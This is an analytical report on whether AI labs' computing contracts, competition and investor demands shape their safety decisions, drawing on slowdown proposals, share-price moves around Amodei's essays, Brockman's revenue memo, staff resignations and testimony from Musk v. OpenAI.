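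Another objection is that competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government help. TechSpot reported in September that the calls for a slowdown had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

The labs have to pay for one generation of research after another while buying enough computers to serve their customers. Hsiao (2026) argues in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a coordinated slowdown could relieve some of this financial pressure, but adds that no public evidence shows that costs motivated the calls for one.

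If each generation of models took 15 months instead of 12, at the same total cost, a lab would spend 20% less on research each year, or $3.8 billion less on a budget the size of OpenAI's in 2025. If its competitors slowed down too, it would not lose customers to them. But long-term contracts would reduce the saving, since the lab would still owe its minimum payments. It would benefit only if it could use the spare computers for something else or sign fewer contracts in future. Large commitments therefore make a slowdown less attractive as a way to save money, unless customers want the spare capacity, as they did in late 2026.

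The financial motive does not explain Anthropic's own delay well. Anthropic stopped without waiting for its competitors to do the same, so it got little of the protection that a coordinated slowdown would bring.

Others think the proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and he still opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Lifland is right about the danger, a six-week delay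 and a 14-day wait are very small concessions. But this disagreement is about how hard alignment is, and it is weak evidence about whether money influenced the plan.

### How share prices moved

Amodei published his first essay on a Saturday. When markets opened on Monday 14 September, shares in chip companies fell sharply. The table combines figures from 郑's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) and Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

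| Company or index | Connection to AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Largest maker of AI chips | −3.4% |
| Broadcom | Supplies Anthropic and lends to it | −4.8% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.3% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | Down more than 6% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −7.3% |
| SoftBank | One of OpenAI's largest investors | −10% |
| Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet | Build data centres and buy chips | Rose |
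| Nasdaq index | American shares, many of them in technology | −0.6% |

Roytburg's explanation is that investors had begun to separate the companies that need AI spending to keep growing from those that could profit by cutting it. On that view, investors saw some of the infrastructure spending as a burden on the companies paying for it. SoftBank's share price is the closest proxy in the table for the market value of OpenAI, whose shares do not trade publicly, but SoftBank also owns many other businesses.

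Analysts at the research firm Bernstein disagreed with the fall in chip and AI stocks, arguing that slowing AI development is not the same as pausing it and that chip demand came more from serving users than from training, according to 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026).

It is also hard to tell how much of the fall the essay caused. 郑 reports that Nvidia lost 8.3% over the five trading days ending 14 September. About 5 percentage points of that came before the essay, during a week in which a researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety and others issued warnings. Investors may already have been reacting to the same worries.

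Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose about 7% at the opening on 30 November, after its November announcement, according to Nolan. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Investors could already read about a training delay in the prospectus, so the rise may have been a response to something else. Amodei had also published a plan for regulation that morning, and unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

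### Separating a reaction from market noise

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much an announcement moved a share price. They first choose the day when investors learned the news. Then they use earlier prices, often from several months of trading, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market does not move, and β is how strongly the share responds to market moves. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. The last step is to compare it with the share's usual day-to-day variation, because a move of a size seen every few weeks is weak evidence that the share reacted to the event.

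Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia's α is zero, its β is 1.5 and its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of two percentage points. It would then normally move one and a half times as much as the Nasdaq index. The index fell by 0.56%, so Nvidia's expected change was −0.84%. It actually fell by 3.36%, which leaves an abnormal return of −2.52%. An abnormal return at least this negative would occur on about one day in ten for no particular reason. A loss of $177 billion in one day can therefore be within the normal range for a company worth $5 trillion.

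Shares in many chip companies fell at once, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But these shares often move together, so ten of them falling is much weaker evidence than ten independent falls would be. Subtracting the market's movement can hide part of the effect, because Nvidia makes up a large part of the market index and AI news moves many other companies in the index.

The method would work badly for Anthropic's announcement because the company's shares had traded on only six days before 30 November, too few to establish how they normally move. A researcher could use other companies as a benchmark, but none is very similar to Anthropic. A better study would collect every pause, delay and safety incident at the listed companies and average the abnormal returns. It is unclear whether anyone has done such a study for the 2026 announcements. The news reports give only the raw price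 changes.

If such a study confirmed the pattern of 14 September, it would suggest that the pressure against slowing down comes more from suppliers than from a lab's own shareholders. Broadcom, for instance, could lose money both as Anthropic's supplier and as its creditor.

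## What executives, staff and court records say about the pressure

Release dates and share prices are only indirect evidence of why a lab acted as it did. People who run labs or work in them can describe motives directly, but most own shares in the company they are describing, and some are suing it or competing with it.

Accounts from executives, staff and court records tend not to distinguish between three kinds of pressure: bills for computing that the lab has already promised to buy, competition from other labs, and investors' demand for growth. If a lab's suppliers cancelled its contracts tomorrow, the bills would disappear, but competitors would still release models and investors would still want growth.

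### Brockman's memo on revenue

On 3 December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's most important measure would be "time-discounted revenue". *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report of the memo. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the term means the present value of future sales, so money that arrives sooner counts for more.

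Discounting does not by itself make a company short-sighted. Suppose one project would bring in $100 million in six months and another $150 million in two years. The slower project is worth more at any discount rate below about 31% a year. Brockman also told staff to plan around six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI", and that instruction probably matters more.

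Brockman also told staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and not to chase "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". Safety testing is usually further from revenue than user numbers are, so a manager who applied this rule strictly would give it low priority. But Brockman was writing about business measures. He said OpenAI would still make long-term bets, and he asked staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission".

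The memo is fairly good evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because Brockman wrote it to direct staff rather than to impress outsiders. His stated reason was that a public company faces "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics", which is pressure from investors. He did not mention computing contracts in the passages that Constantin quotes, but they may still have influenced the memo. OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below target, it expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, and it was struggling to raise $20 billion. Economic theory predicts the most distortion at a company in this position.

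OpenAI had been vaguer in June, when it said it might not go public for some time because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". The remark is weak evidence because OpenAI did not name the plans, which could have involved research projects with no early revenue or losses it preferred not to explain every quarter.

Mawson (2026) reports in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company needed to stabilise its finances before listing, especially given its large computing obligations. The comment refers directly to these obligations, but it comes third-hand, through an investment firm's summary of a Reuters report. It also suggests that the obligations were a reason to delay the listing, which would be unexpected if they were pushing OpenAI to rush.

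### Amodei on buying too much computing

Dario Amodei gave the clearest statement by any executive about the danger of these contracts in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic had not bought far more computing power if he really expected AI to match a "country of geniuses" within one to three years.

Amodei answered with an example. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold each year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion a year, but Anthropic had to order computing capacity a year or two ahead, before knowing whether this would happen. If it ordered $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to just $250 billion. Amodei therefore planned for hundreds of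 billions of dollars and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers.

Patel's question is a good test of sincerity, since a lab that believed its forecasts should be willing to bet on them. Patel thought Amodei's caution would also suit someone who expected the big revenue to take ten years. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly businesses would adopt it, which might take from one to five years. His answer is reasonable, because if a one-year delay would ruin the company, even someone who thought a delay unlikely should not bet everything against it. But Anthropic's spending therefore cannot confirm that Amodei believes his boldest forecasts.

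He had an interest in sounding prudent, and he contrasted Anthropic with competitors who, in his view, had not "written down the spreadsheet". The company's later accounts support his main point. By the third quarter its annualized revenue was almost seven times the January rate, and it had to buy expensive short-term capacity because it had ordered too little. It has since promised $900.9 billion over almost two decades, which is still less than a fifth of the $5 trillion, five-year order he had ruled out.

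In the same interview, Amodei said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents the remark as an admission that the company struggles to balance safety with profit. Amodei made it after Patel asked whether AI coding tools really made programmers faster, and he was arguing that a company under such pressure could not risk fooling itself. He did speak of the pressure "to survive economically, while also keeping our values", which partly supports the article's reading, but he was describing the effort to keep revenue growing tenfold, not the payments due on contracts.

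Amodei also explained what happens when a lab misjudges demand. In his simplified example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for computing, uses half of it to serve customers and half for research, and earns $150 billion. The table extends his example to lower and higher demand.

| Computing that customers use | Revenue | Profit or loss | Computing left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25bn | $75bn | −$25bn | $75bn |
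| $50bn | $150bn | +$50bn | $50bn |
| $75bn | $225bn | +$125bn | $25bn |

A lab that commits to buying more computing capacity than it needs is short of money, but it could use some of the spare capacity for safety research. If it commits to too little, it makes a good profit but has to choose whether customers or researchers get the limited capacity. Large commitments could therefore help safety research by leaving more computing capacity for it, while threatening it by straining the lab's finances.

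### What staff have said

The best-known complaint by a safety researcher was partly about a shortage of computing power. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month, so he had some reason to criticise his old employer, but his complaint about computing power can be checked against OpenAI's public promise. He blamed products rather than infrastructure spending, and he wrote before OpenAI signed its largest infrastructure contracts.

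Researchers who left later were similarly unspecific about money. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, described competition between labs when he said in January 2025 that even a lab that wanted to be careful could not be, because others might cut corners to catch up. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote on resigning in February 2026 that employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he did not say where the pressure came from.

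Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI that same month, came closest to discussing costs. She accepted that AI was expensive to run and that advertising could help pay for it, but warned that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to break its own rules. She meant the cost of running models for users, which would rise with demand whether or not OpenAI had signed long contracts.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An international effort makes most sense if the signatories think that no lab, and perhaps no country, can safely slow down alone, so the letter is better evidence of competitive pressure than of financial pressure. It is also hard to know how representative the signatories were, since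 they were a minority of the industry's staff. Anthropic alone had 2,500 employees in February.

### Shares and silence

Labs usually pay staff partly in shares or options, which employees earn over several years. Suppose an OpenAI employee held shares worth $2 million when investors valued the company at $852 billion, as they did in March 2026. The same shares would be worth about $2.9 million at the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking by December, ignoring dilution from new shares. If the valuation halved instead, they would be worth $1 million.

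Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, called a tender offer. OpenAI's offer in August 2026 was worth $7 billion, according to *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up* (Hunt, 2026). Shortly before such a sale, employees have much the same interest in good publicity as a company that is raising money. Rewarding staff for the company's success was part of OpenAI's design from the beginning. In a 2015 email published by TechEmails in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sam Altman proposed a nonprofit whose staff would still get "startup-like compensation if it works".

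An employee therefore protects an investment by praising the company's safety work and may give up money by criticising it. The 1,100 signatories deserve some credit because a real slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, but signing a letter with many colleagues is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

For years OpenAI also discouraged criticism more directly. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't sign exit papers promising never to disparage the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would not take back anyone's shares. Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it.

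Agreements like these make it hard to tell why former employees stay silent. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, 20 of them have a serious complaint, and 15 of those 20 sign an agreement. The public hears from five people and can't tell the 15 silenced critics from the 80 who had nothing to say. The same problem appears in Dye's model of companies that withhold test results. So even if there were few complaints before May 2024, that would be poor evidence that OpenAI's staff were content.

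Whistleblower laws may help regulators learn a good deal about AI labs while adding little to what the public knows, because reports usually stay confidential. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers, but it mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. It gives no specific protection to someone who talks to a journalist. American securities law also protects people who report fraud to the SEC, and can pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties in a large case. An employee could qualify for such an award by reporting that a lab misled its investors about a safety test, but not by reporting that it rushed the test without misleading them.

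### What Musk v. OpenAI revealed

Courts can force people to produce documents they never meant to publish. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Both sides had a lot at stake. Musk owned a competing lab, xAI, through SpaceX. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and award up to $134 billion to its nonprofit arm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

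The two sides agreed that OpenAI had needed far more money than donors would give. OpenAI says its founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, largely for computing. OpenAI chose which old emails to publish, but one of them came from Musk, who told the founders in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Brockman testified that computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026).

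The evidence also shows that competition created a need for computing, which in turn brought in investors. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that in 2017 the founders were looking for enough money to compete with Google. Microsoft and other backers wanted a financial return, Fortune (2025) explains, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company that could offer them one. Altman told the jury that this was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The pressure at that time came from computing OpenAI hoped to buy, years before it owed hundreds of billions of dollars under contracts.

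A private note Brockman wrote in November 2017 is the most direct evidence that a need for capital affected what a lab's leaders felt able to say. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes Musk's lawyer, who said the ruling that cited the note confirmed there was substantial evidence of false assurances to Musk. The note could equally show that Brockman was trying not to make a promise he might break. In either case, it concerns the company's structure, not what its models could do or how dangerous they were.

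Personal wealth was also a motive. Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a journal entry from the same year that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman testified that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost him about $300 million.

The testimony on safety was more mixed. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, said the company had become more focused on products and less on research. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she resigned after learning that OpenAI would dissolve her team. She accepted that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing but said the mission did not necessarily need it. She also said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it,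 according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She thought the model posed no great risk but said ignoring the process set a bad precedent. Her testimony is more believable because she conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's, even though Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness.

Several other witnesses questioned Altman's honesty. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reports. He estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he was risking a lot of money by testifying to this. Tasha McCauley, a former director, said the board had doubted that it could trust what Altman told it. She had joined believing that OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors, but the board could resist that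 pressure only if its chief executive kept it informed.

Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had wrongly told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid at least $300,000, said a board should not tolerate such conduct. He was assuming the lawyer's account was true, so his opinion is not evidence for it.

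On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). The verdict therefore does not clear OpenAI of the accusations about safety or make the documents any less authentic. Musk said he would appeal.

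### How often anyone mentions the bills

The table sorts the main pieces of testimony by the pressure they name.

| Evidence | Main reason for caution | Written support | Pressure named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's memo, 2026 | He owns a large stake | The memo itself | Investors |
| Amodei on buying computing, 2026 | He wanted to look prudent | Later accounts show a shortage of computing | Bills |
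| Friar on listing, 2026 | The remark is third-hand | None | Bills |
| Leike's resignation, 2024 | He joined a competitor | OpenAI's promise of computing | Products |
| Adler's warning, 2025 | It was one person's view | None | Competition |
| Sharma's resignation, 2026 | He gave few details | His letter | Unclear |
| Hitzig's resignation, 2026 | She was predicting, not reporting | OpenAI did introduce advertising | Advertising revenue |
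| Employees' letter, 2026 | The signatories chose themselves | The letter itself | Competition, by implication |
| Campbell's testimony, 2026 | One side called her | OpenAI did dissolve her team | Products |
| OpenAI's founding documents, 2015 to 2018 | Each side chose what helped it | Emails and private notes | Competition and a need for capital |

Only two of the ten mention a lab's spending commitments. Amodei cited them as a reason to buy less computing power, and Friar reportedly cited them as a reason to delay a share sale. Neither said the commitments had changed what a lab told the public about its models or how carefully it tested them.

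Executives have a strong reason not to admit that spending commitments shape what they say about capability or safety, since anyone suing the company could quote them. The lack of an admission is therefore weak evidence that the commitments have no effect. Staff had less reason to hold back, but few of them would have seen the contracts, and those who left before 2025 were describing a company that had not yet signed the largest ones. Staff can also feel the effects of the contracts without recognizing the cause. Without its supplier contracts, OpenAI would have burned less cash and depended less on new investors, and Brockman might not have needed to tell everyone to think about revenue.
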